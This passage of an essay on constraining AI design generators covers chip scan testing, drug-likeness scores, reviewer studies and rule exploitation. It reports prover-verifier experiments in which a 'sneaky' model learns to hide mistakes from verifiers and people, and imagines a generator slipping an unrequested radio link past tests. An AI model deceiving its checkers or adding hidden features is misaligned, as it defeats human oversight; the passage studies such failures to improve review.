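Engineers can add a scan chain to a finished design only if the design already follows certain rules. Agrawal and Bushnell require every storage element to run on a clock, and every clock to be controllable from the chip's pins. IBM's stricter method, which Eichelberger and Williams proposed in *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977), requires that a circuit's correct operation not depend on how quickly its signals rise and fall. Thompson's tone circuit could not have met any of these requirements, since it had no clock and depended on the exact delays along its wires.

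The rules also discourage redundant gates, which do not affect a circuit's logical result. If such a gate fails, the output may not change, and then no test can detect the fault. Yet some redundant gates are useful. Breuer and Carlan give the example of a gate that suppresses a brief false signal when control passes from one part of a circuit to another. Another example is a circuit in which three copies of a unit vote on the answer. The circuit keeps working when one copy fails, but this also hides the failure from a tester. Breuer and Carlan recommend keeping such redundancy and adding a way to switch it off during tests.

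### Why chip makers accepted the cost

The later a fault is found, the more it usually costs to find. Panda gives a rule of thumb that the cost rises tenfold at each stage, from $0.30 for a single chip to $3 on a circuit board, $30 in a complete system and $300 once the system is in use.

The number of faulty chips that reach later stages depends on fault coverage, the share of possible faults that the tests can detect. Electronic Design's *Using DFT in ASICs* describes a model by T. W. Williams. If Y is the share of manufactured chips that are good and T is the fault coverage, the share of faulty chips among those that pass is

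D = 1 − Y^(1 − T).

Suppose half of the chips are good. With 90% test coverage, 6.7% of the chips that pass are faulty, and with 99% coverage, only 0.7% are. If every faulty chip failed in use and each failure cost $300, the average cost per chip sold would be about $20 at 90% coverage and $2 at 99%. The $18 saving would easily pay for 10% more silicon on a cheap chip.

High coverage was very hard to reach without scan. Panda reports that the computing time needed to generate and check tests grows roughly with the cube of the number of gates, so a chip with ten times as many gates takes about 1,000 times as long. Agrawal and Bushnell compare two versions of a circuit with 2,781 gates of logic and 179 storage elements:

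| | Without scan | With full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gates | None | 15.7% |
| Fault coverage | 70.0% | 99.1% |
| Computing time to generate tests | 5,533 s | 5 s |
| Length of the test | 414 ticks | 105,662 ticks |

The test became about 255 times longer, but the tests took about a thousandth of the time to generate and missed far fewer faults.

Scan also became easy to use. Earlier methods relied on experts who studied each circuit and added test points by hand. With scan, software can check the design rules, insert the selectors, connect the chain and generate the tests. Breuer and Carlan expected scan to be unsuitable for chips with more than a few hundred storage elements, because shifting would take too long. Dividing the elements among several chains made scan practical for much larger chips.

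Rival companies faced the same costs and reached similar solutions. NASA's guide describes versions of scan from IBM, Nippon Electric, Sperry Univac and Fujitsu. A company that left out test access would have saved some silicon but spent more on testing and repairs, so scan's success is only weak evidence that companies would keep to a restriction that mainly benefits other people.

An AI generator's developers could probably add test access in a similar way. *VeriRAG* (2025) describes a system in which language models repair circuit descriptions that break the test rules. The system accepts a repair only if software can still turn the description into a circuit, the new version follows the test rules, and a logical check shows that it is equivalent to the original. The generator that produced the original would not need any information about testing. But a circuit that works through stray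 electrical effects probably can't be repaired in a way that preserves its logic.

Test access can also weaken security. Yang, Wu and Karri point out in *Secure Scan* that a scan chain can expose secrets stored in a chip.

### What scan tests cannot show

Scan tests check whether each chip matches its design, but they can't show that the design is right. The software calculates the expected answers from the design itself, so a design error affects the chip and the expected answers in the same way. NASA's guide gives the example of a counter with eight registers. The tests can confirm that the registers are wired as the circuit diagram specifies, but not that the counter in the diagram overflows at the right number. Engineers have to write separate tests for that, based on what they want the counter to do.

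For the same reason, scan tests would not reveal a hazard that a design generator built in. If a generator added an unrequested radio link to a pump controller, every correctly made copy would contain the link and pass the tests. The equivalence check in VeriRAG has the same limitation, because it checks that the repaired design behaves like the original, which would already include the link.

Even as a check on manufacturing, the tests miss more defects than the industry expects. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of every million processors and other computing chips in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with the expected 100 to 500. In one large group of machines, tests done before they entered service found only 12% of the defective machines. Some chips deteriorate after they leave the factory, and manufacturers consider it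 impractical to test each chip for more than a few minutes.

Stuck-at faults and similar models are also poor proxies for real defects. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one broad class of defects, the tests' success in catching more than 90% of the defective chips can't be explained by the models, so the tests caught those chips largely by luck. A chip can therefore have very high fault coverage and still contain a defect that none of the modelled faults resembles.

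Test access may still help someone investigate an unfamiliar design. Sperry Univac's version could copy values from a chip without stopping it, which would let a reviewer follow what the chip does from one moment to the next. But the reviewer would have to work out what the values mean. Thompson and Layzell could probe the signals inside the tone circuit but never found out how it measured time.

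## Drug-likeness rules in machine-designed molecules

Medicinal chemists already restrict many of their design generators to fairly conventional molecules. Around 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible, and most would be useless as medicines or impossible to make. Chemists therefore use simple rules and scores to keep a generator's designs close to existing drugs and to molecules a laboratory could produce. They adopted these restrictions to save time and money rather than to help safety reviewers.

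### The rule of five

A drug that patients swallow has to dissolve in the gut and pass through cell membranes to reach the blood. Lipinski, Lombardo and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental and computational approaches to estimate solubility and permeability in drug discovery*, gave four warning signs that a molecule will do this badly:

| Property | Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | Above 500 | Large molecules pass through membranes less easily |
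| log P, a measure of greasiness | Above 5 | Greasy molecules dissolve poorly in water |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | More than 5 | They cling to water, which keeps the molecule out of the fatty membrane |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | More than 10 | Same as for donors |

A log P of 5 means the molecule is 100,000 times more concentrated in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water when the two liquids are in contact. Donors are mostly hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and chemists count acceptors by adding up the nitrogen and oxygen atoms. The rule gets its name because all four limits are multiples of five.

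The rule of five came from 2,245 compounds that had entered Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients, according to BioCentury's *Deconstructing the rule of five* (2018). Pirie, Stanway-Gordon and colleagues (2024) explain in *An analysis of the physicochemical properties of oral drugs* that the limits were based on the 90th percentile of each property. Roughly a tenth of the original compounds therefore exceeded any given limit. A molecule fails the rule only if it exceeds at least two limits.

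The rule predicts absorption but not safety. Lipinski (2000), in *Drug-like properties and the causes of poor solubility and poor permeability*, argues that simple filters can predict how the body absorbs and processes a drug, but not which biological targets the drug will affect. The compounds used to derive the rule had passed early safety trials, but many unsafe molecules also have a low molecular weight and few hydrogen-bonding groups.

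### Scoring drug-likeness from 0 to 1

A generator cannot use a pass-or-fail rule to choose between two molecules that both pass. In *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012) replaced the rule with a score called the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED). They measured eight properties of 771 approved oral drugs. Four of the properties come from the rule of five. The others are the molecule's polar surface area and its numbers of rotatable bonds, aromatic rings (a common type of flat ring) and "structural alerts". The alerts come from a list of 94 groups of atoms that may damage DNA, react with other molecules or be handled poorly by the body.

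For each property, Bickerton and colleagues fitted a curve to the values found among the drugs and scaled it so that its peak was 1. The height of the curve at a molecule's own value is its desirability, d, for that property. QED is a weighted geometric mean of the eight desirabilities:

QED = exp(Σwᵢ ln dᵢ / Σwᵢ).

In a weighted geometric mean, one very bad property can pull down the whole score, by an amount that depends on its weight. In the weights that Bickerton and colleagues used for most of their analysis, structural alerts have 0.95, acceptors have 0.05, and all eight weights add up to 3.92. A molecule with a desirability of 0.01 for structural alerts scores 0.33 if it is otherwise ideal. If the 0.01 is for its number of acceptors instead, the molecule scores 0.94.

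The researchers looked for weights that made the scores carry as much information as possible, which favoured properties that are hard to predict from the others. The large weight on structural alerts came from this method and was not chosen for safety.

The antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil, Seroxat) passes the rule of five, with a molecular weight of 329, a log P between 3 and 4, one donor and four acceptors. Its QED is 0.935, the highest of all 771 drugs. The heartburn drug cimetidine also passes the rule of five, but its QED is only 0.207. A generator that had to keep QED above 0.5 would never have proposed cimetidine, although it became a widely used medicine.

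Chemists' preferences roughly follow QED scores. Bickerton and colleagues used a survey in which 79 chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca said whether they would work on various compounds. The compounds they accepted had an average QED of 0.67, compared with 0.49 for those they rejected and 0.34 for those they rejected as too complex.

### Estimating whether a molecule can be made

A molecule's synthetic accessibility score runs from 1 (easy to make) to 10 (very hard to make). Ertl and Schuffenhauer (2009), in *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules*, built it from two parts. The first measures how common the molecule's fragments are, assuming that common fragments are easy to make. To measure this, they broke 934,046 known molecules into fragments and counted how often each kind appeared. Of the 605,864 kinds they found, 51% appeared only once. The second part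 is a complexity penalty for large size, unusual ring systems, rings of more than eight atoms, and carbon atoms whose attachments can be arranged in two mirror-image ways.

The score explained 89% of the variation in nine chemists' average ratings of 40 molecules. The complexity penalty alone explained 87%, so familiarity added little in this small test. Averaging was important because individual chemists often disagree. Ertl and Schuffenhauer cite a study of 13 chemists in which a second chemist rejected only 24% of the compounds that the first had rejected. A single reviewer's sense of what looks reasonable would therefore be an unreliable basis for restricting a generator.

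The score also only approximates how hard a molecule is to make. A rare fragment may be hard to make or may just be new. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, point out that moving a single group of atoms can change the whole method of production, even though the two molecules look almost the same. *Estimating the synthetic accessibility of molecules with building block and reaction-aware SAScore* describes a newer version of the score that accounts for available ingredients and reactions.

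### How generators use the scores

The simplest method is to let the generator search freely and filter its proposals afterwards. Developers can also train it on molecules that are easy to make, so that it learns to propose similar ones. Or they can include drug-likeness or ease of production in the generator's objective, much like the complexity penalties described earlier.

The method of combining scores affects which molecules rank highest. The generator in *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites* averages QED with a score for how well the molecule fits its target. Suppose one molecule scores 0.9 for fit and 0.1 for QED, while another scores 0.5 for both. Their averages are equal, so an excellent fit can make up for an unfamiliar structure. Gao and Coley instead multiply the main score by a score for ease of production. Multiplying fit by QED in the same way would give the first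 molecule 0.09 and the second 0.25.

QED works poorly as the only objective. *DOCKSTRING*, a set of tests for molecule generators, found that generators could not raise it above 0.948, a level that molecules in existing databases already reach. The paper recommends using QED as a soft constraint alongside another objective.

### What unrestricted generators propose

Early generators often did well on benchmarks without producing useful molecules. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues beat every generator but one on a popular benchmark by making tiny changes to molecules from the training data. This worked because the benchmark counted almost any altered molecule as novel. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* describes the program they used, AddCarbon, as trivially simple.

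Renz and colleagues also studied generators that optimized a machine-learning model's predictions. They rescored the resulting molecules with control models that the generators had not optimized against, and found that some of the apparent improvement came from quirks of the first model or its training data.

Gao and Coley tested whether chemists could make the molecules that generators proposed. They used a program that works backwards from a molecule through known reactions to ingredients that suppliers sell. The program found routes for only 68.3% of a sample of known compounds from the ChEMBL database, so a failure doesn't prove a molecule can't be made. But when three generators optimized molecules for a set of hard objectives, the program found routes for only 30.2% of their top candidates. For some objectives, none of a generator's top 100 molecules had a route, so filtering them afterwards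 would have left nothing.

Including the synthetic accessibility score in the objective raised the share of molecules with a synthesis route from 30.2% to 80.2%. It also reduced performance, and for some objectives the best candidate's main score fell by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and Coley argue that it is fairer to compare only molecules with a route, since nobody can use the others. On that measure, the restricted search sometimes did better, because the unrestricted search had concentrated on molecules for which the program found no route. They suggest searching without the score first and adding it only if the candidates with routes are worse than the rest.

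### Building molecules from purchasable parts

A stricter approach is to let a generator propose only molecules that it can make from a list of ingredients. *A Model to Search for Synthesizable Molecules* (Bradshaw, Paige and colleagues, 2019) describes Molecule Chef, a generator that selects ingredients that suppliers sell and uses a second model to predict what they will form when they react. Chemists can then examine the proposed reaction as well as the molecule.

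Molecule Chef was limited to a single reaction step. *A generative model for molecule generation based on chemical reaction trees* (2021) extends the idea to several steps and uses a separate route-finding program to compare the results. The program found routes for about half of the molecules from a generator without such restrictions, 65.6% of Molecule Chef's, and a higher share of the new generator's.

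A generator that starts from purchasable ingredients scored only 65.6%, perhaps partly because the two programs differ on which reactions work. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) attributes such differences to the programs' reaction rules. The paper therefore counts every molecule from a reaction-based generator as makeable, even if another program can't find a route. A developer who reports that 100% of a generator's molecules are makeable may mean only that they all follow the generator's own rules.

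The 2025 generator can propose any molecule, but is trained to favour ones that can be made, using feedback from a route-finding program. This program can find several routes to the same molecule, but using it takes more computing than building from a parts list. A laboratory result gives some idea of how reliable known reactions are. Gao and Coley cite a search of 99 million molecules, mostly enumerated from such reactions, in which chemists made 86% of the 51 top-ranking molecules they attempted.

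### Approved drugs that break the rule

Pirie and colleagues studied 371 oral drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2000 to 2022. The table compares the 1997 limits with the limits the same method would give for the newer drugs.

| Property | 1997 limit | Limit from newer drugs | Newer drugs over the 1997 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 500 | 589 | 27% |
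| log P | 5 | 5.8 | 20% |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 5 | 4 | 1% |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 10 | 10 | 6% |

Of the drugs, 17% failed the rule by exceeding at least two limits. A generator that strictly followed the rule would have missed about one in six of the oral drugs approved from 2000 to 2022. The share that failed was 12% in 2000–2009, 20% in 2010–2019 and 18% in 2020–2022. It was 6% in Bickerton and colleagues' collection, which included many older drugs.

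Shultz (2019), in *Two Decades under the Influence of the Rule of Five*, concludes from the rising weight of oral drugs that molecular weight is not a "drug-like" property. Shultz also doubts that any such properties exist, and warns that a property doesn't become a valid test just because its typical values have stayed the same. Pirie and colleagues agree that chemists shouldn't treat the limits as rigid, but still recommend smaller molecules where possible, because most approved drugs remain within them.

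Shultz's evidence is strong against a fixed weight limit of 500, since the typical weight could hardly have risen so much if biology had set that limit. But it doesn't show that weight is irrelevant, because chemists may have learned to compensate for it, for example by keeping the number of donors low. All 64 drugs that failed the rule in Pirie and colleagues' collection weighed more than 500, but only two had more than five donors. A limit on donors might therefore exclude far fewer useful drugs than a limit on weight.

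### Natural products, cyclic molecules and protein degraders

*Rule of five in 2015 and beyond* (Lipinski, 2016) reports that most of the drugs a strict rule would exclude are natural products, which living things make. The rule was never meant to apply to them, but companies often use it as a general filter. Cyclosporine A, a ring-shaped peptide that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, has a molecular weight of about 1,200. Lipinski attributes its absorption to chameleon-like behaviour, in which it forms hydrogen bonds within itself and so hides the parts that would otherwise bind to water.

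Pirie and colleagues' collection contained ten drugs with a ring of at least 12 atoms, and nine of them failed the rule. A generator that also used the synthetic accessibility score would avoid such molecules even more strongly, because that score penalizes large rings.

Protein degraders, a newer group of drugs, make the cell destroy a protein, whereas most drugs block the protein or change its activity. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* describes one kind, the PROTAC, as a two-headed molecule. One head attaches to the target protein and the other to part of the cell's disposal system. The two heads and the link between them make the molecule large. Vepdegestrant, a PROTAC taken as a pill for advanced breast cancer, has a molecular weight of about 724, so a generator with a hard limit of 500 could not have proposed it.

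The FDA (2026) approved vepdegestrant on May 1, 2026, for patients whose tumours have mutations in the ESR1 gene. Its developer, Arvinas (2026), describes it as the first approved PROTAC. In the main trial, half of these patients went at least 5 months without their disease getting worse, compared with 2.1 months for those on an existing drug. BioSpace's *FDA clears Pfizer, Arvinas’ novel breast cancer therapy despite mixed data* notes that the drug showed no significant benefit across all patients in the trial. *Veppanu launch brings new option for advanced breast cancer* (Pinching, 2026) reports that the drug went on sale in the United States in August 2026.

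Some degraders can be much smaller because they don't need a second binding end. *BMS bags first FDA approval for CELMoD franchise* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA approved one such drug, Zenbexus, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Drugs in its family change which proteins the cell's disposal system breaks down. A restriction on size would therefore not rule out protein degradation altogether.

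Removing the restriction would not guarantee that a generator found drugs that break the rule. Lipinski describes the cancer drug candidate navitoclax as one of the rare exceptions to the rule that are not natural products, and says that discovering it took a lot of expertise, time and money. A generator would also need a way to predict how well the body absorbs large molecules, because simple rules predict this poorly.

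### Whether conforming candidates fail less often

Bickerton and colleagues cite several studies in which heavier and greasier compounds were more likely to fail at each stage of clinical development. They also cite a study in which candidates with a log P below 3 and a large polar surface area were less likely to fail safety tests in animals.

These studies compare properties such as weight and greasiness, so they are only indirect evidence that passing the rule of five helps. Companies may also accept heavier molecules mainly for difficult targets, where any candidate would be more likely to fail. The average new compound still passes the rule, although compounds have become heavier and greasier since 1997. Bickerton and colleagues think this trend may partly explain why drug research became less productive. They also warn that a pass-or-fail rule lets compounds drift towards its limits.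 A generator that gets a better score for larger molecules would probably propose many that weigh just under 500 daltons.

The share of approved drugs that break the rule can't settle the matter either, because success rates also depend on the share of candidates that broke it. Suppose 17% of approved drugs broke the rule. If 30% of the candidates entering trials also broke it, conforming candidates succeeded about twice as often as the others (0.83/0.70 compared with 0.17/0.30). If only 10% of candidates broke it, conforming candidates succeeded about half as often. Pirie and colleagues acknowledge that analyses like theirs lack a suitable group of unsuccessful compounds for comparison.

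### What a reviewer gains

Reviewers have more experience to draw on when a molecule follows drug-likeness rules. Models that predict absorption or toxicity learn from known compounds and tend to be more accurate for molecules that resemble them. Reviewers can also use structural alerts to spot groups of atoms that have caused problems before. If the generator built the molecule using known reactions, they can check each step and work out which leftover ingredients and by-products to test for.

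Drug-likeness rules don't explain how a drug acts in the body. QED depends only on the molecule's structure, so it is the same whichever proteins the molecule affects. These restrictions therefore make molecules more conventional but not necessarily more inspectable. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, has a molecular weight of 258 and easily passes the rule of five. Good absorption can even make a harmful molecule more dangerous, because more of it reaches the blood. Regulators therefore require safety tests and clinical trials for a molecule even if it meets every limit.

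## How much restrictions help reviewers find hazards

Engineers can measure how much a restriction reduces performance by running the same search with and without it. Measuring how much it helps reviewers is harder, because an experimenter would have to plant hazards in restricted and unrestricted designs and count how many the reviewers found in each. The count would still cover only hazards that the experimenter had thought of. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies of people checking price predictions, arithmetic or software, and some of it is discouraging.

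### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 online workers, on whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. One version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used six more features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the two versions gave the same prediction for each apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

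In the first two experiments, participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed far more accurately than the rest, so in that sense they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's output, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

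The researchers also included apartments that the formula badly overpriced. It added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment was $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one bathroom. The table shows how seeing the formula affected people's ability to correct this mistake.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
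|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing any predictions | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Without the warning, people corrected it less; with it, no significant difference |

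Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight features and their weights also made the worst price estimates of any group with a formula.

These participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time, whereas a design reviewer is usually an expert who looks for faults in the design itself. The researchers were in a position closer to a reviewer's, and seeing the formula helped them. They could tell from the weight on bathrooms which apartments it would get wrong, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Inspectability may therefore help most when the reviewer is looking for ways to make a design fail. A city could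 encourage this by asking its reviewers to list the conditions that might make a footbridge collapse before it shows them the generator's calculations.

### Solutions trained to be checkable

Developers can also train an AI system to produce work that is easy to check. OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a large language model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

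The researchers then trained the large model, the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The next verifier trained on each round's deceptive solutions, so the prover's earlier tricks stopped working.

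After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60% of problems and the other model solved 80%.

The results depended on how capable the verifier was. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and training became unstable. Training with a verifier that matched the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have worked better. Still, the result suggests that if a design generator's only reviewer is an equally capable AI system, training the generator to pass that review may do little to make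 its designs readable for people.

The training also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes. People became worse at spotting the flaws in its sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, although this finding comes from a pilot test with problems in its design.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite solutions so that the first would not have to sacrifice accuracy. Kim and Lee tested this with much smaller models. One model solved the problems, and a "translator" rewrote its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, while a single prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done in 2024 was right on 22.3%. The translations became shorter and better structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

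Translation would help less with physical designs than with sums. Any valid argument can show that a sum is right, but engineers have to build the design itself. A translator could write a clear safety argument for a tangled circuit, but the product would still contain that circuit. For software, a translator could rewrite the program, and another program could check that the two versions behave identically.

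Both methods also need training examples with known answers. These exist for arithmetic, but a developer can't label a design as dangerous if nobody has recognized the danger.

### How much reviewers can check

A readable design helps reviewers find hazards only if they have time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

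| Kind of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

At the start, about 11 of every 100 changes received no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of those 310 received no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

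The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes over the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss many defects. For example, if a pump controller opens the wrong valve only during a rare power failure, its owners may not find out for years.

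A restriction on designs could make up for review time lost to a heavier workload. Suppose each hour a reviewer spends on a design uncovers half of the remaining hazards. A reviewer who spends two hours on each design misses 25% of the hazards. If the workload doubles, leaving one hour per design, the reviewer misses 50%. A restriction that let the reviewer work twice as fast would bring the share missed back to 25%, unless managers responded by doubling the number of designs again.

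A limit on size might help too. The typical AI-written change at this company had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. After allowing for size, the AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. He and colleagues caution that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard the changes were to understand.

### Reviewing after an AI system has gone first

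A company short of reviewers may have an AI system list a design's hazards and a person check the list. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can leave more hazards undiscovered than having the person work alone. The argument is a mathematical theory whose numbers are assumed, not measured.

Siddique describes four ways in which the list could weaken a reviewer, and assumes how much of the reviewer's normal ability to find what the AI missed would remain after each. The list may narrow the reviewer's idea of what counts as a hazard (80% remains), checking it may take up most of their effort (30%), they may drop concerns that the AI did not list (70%), and managers may allow less time because the list took only minutes to produce (60%). Multiplied together, these leave about 10%.

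Suppose a person working alone would find 85% of the hazards, and the AI system finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the share they find between them is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

The reviewer alone would have found 85% of the hazards. If the reviewer goes first and the AI then suggests additions, Siddique's formula gives 90%. With these starting figures, letting the AI go first is better than leaving it out only if the reviewer keeps at least 67% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Researchers could plant hazards in designs to test directly whether reviewers keep that much.

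Siddique also gives a figure of 88% for people and an AI system that work separately and then pool their findings, but this assumes three people. With one person, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% that person would find alone. Pooling can only add findings, so the assumed numbers must be inconsistent.

Some evidence supports the general idea. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did no harm when people had already made their own estimates. Siddique also cites a 2024 test in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Current models would probably do better, but a better list might make reviewers less inclined to look for anything missing from it.

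Siddique recommends that reviewers examine a design before they use AI assistance. Inspectable designs make this possible, because reviewers can go first only if the design makes sense without the AI's explanation.

### When nobody asks the right question

A reviewer can understand every part of a design and still overlook what makes it dangerous. AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (johnswentworth, 2020). Someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and its owner posts the plans online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes if asked, but it is now too late to withdraw the plans.

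Wentworth argues that powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, which are also the problems whose dangers people are least likely to know. Wentworth points out in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that testing doesn't solve this, because passing a test won't alert anyone that a fusion power generator's design could be turned into a bomb.

An inspectable design would make a physicist more likely to notice the danger before the plans were released. But if nobody noticed in time, an inspectable design would also make the fusion generator easier to turn into a weapon. Allowing only conventional designs would give better protection, since people have had time to discover how familiar machines can be misused, but it would also rule out the fusion generator and the clean power it could supply.

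In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected that no technology is safe in every circumstance, and that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from accidents and built better tools. Wentworth compared relying on users to rolling a die every time someone uses the system, so an unlucky roll is inevitable. Shah hopes the rolls will become rare enough to keep the total risk small. If the risk of a disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance never reaches 2%. Shah's reply therefore depends on how fast people learn, and they can't learn from a disaster that ends civilization.

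The commenter Noosphere89 sees the scenario as a misuse problem and would restrict access to the AI system. Wentworth agrees that restricted access is necessary but thinks it isn't enough, because a small group of well-meaning users could make the same mistake. Another commenter points out that a bomb-maker would also need materials and a lot of electricity, which governments can monitor.

Abram Demski would have the AI system help only once it believes the user understands the consequences. Wentworth goes further and wants a powerful system to have its own model of what people want, so it can check its designs against that model. This conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for keeping information about people out of the generator.

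An easier precaution is to ask "How could this hurt someone?" about every design, which would probably have been enough in Wentworth's scenario. In practice, though, an AI system might answer that a design is safe and give reasons that the reviewer can't evaluate. If the design is inspectable, the AI can raise hazards that no person would have thought of, and people can check its claims about them.

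### Whether AI reviewers make readable designs unnecessary

If AI systems do most of the reviewing, there may be less reason to sacrifice performance so that people can read the designs. How much less depends partly on whether the AI reviewers miss the same hazards as each other.

The best comparisons come from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms that only AI reviewers made were correct 81.8% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI system. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would.

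*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. These results support using AI reviewers alongside people, though finding flaws in a paper differs from finding hazards in a design.

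How much AI reviewers' mistakes overlap matters more for safety than the average quality of their reviews. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of hazards. Three reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would together miss one hazard in 1,000, while three with the same blind spots would miss 100. A generator built on a similar model might share those blind spots.

People can check whether AI reviewers are missing hazards without reading every design. Suppose AI reviewers have approved 1,000 designs, and 2% of these contain a hazard that all the reviewers missed. If people examine 50 of the designs at random, there is about a 64% chance that at least one contains such a hazard. This works only if people can recognize the hazard, so every design has to be inspectable even though people will inspect only one in 20.

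Readable designs matter less where an exact check covers the hazard, such as a proof that a program never exceeds its memory limit. No one can write such a check for a use that nobody has imagined, so readability matters more when the hazard depends on how people will use the product.

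## How competitors exploit design rules

A restriction that helps reviewers now may help much less once designers have a reason to get around it. A rule-maker usually wants something hard to measure, such as a bridge that is easy to inspect, and so writes a rule about something easy to measure, such as the number of joints. Competitors then look for designs that satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. When one succeeds, others copy the design or complain, the rule-maker amends the rule, and the search starts again.

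Suppose the city limits its footbridge to eight joints. A generator could merge five ordinary joints into one large steel casting with hidden cavities. The casting would count as one joint but would be harder to inspect than the five it replaced. This is rule exploitation, because the design follows the rule as written but defeats its purpose. Similarly, molecule generators beat a benchmark by making trivial changes to known molecules, and navies exploited treaty limits on warships.

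The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In ordinary bridges, fewer joints probably mean less to inspect, because nobody has a reason to build bridges where that isn't true until a limit on joints provides one.

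Formula One has many examples of teams exploiting design rules, because its technical rules are detailed and teams spend heavily on finding gaps in them. The rules are mostly meant to promote close racing, safety and limited spending, not to make cars easy to understand. But the same methods would work on any rule with a measurable test.

### The Brabham fan car

In 1978 Formula One's rules banned movable parts whose primary purpose was aerodynamic. Brabham's designer, Gordon Murray, put a large fan at the back of the team's BT46B. The fan drew air through a radiator on top of the engine, but it also sucked air out from under the car, where flexible skirts sealed the gap to the ground. The low pressure pulled the car onto the track, so it could corner faster. Brabham argued that the fan's primary purpose was cooling because most of the air went to cooling the engine.

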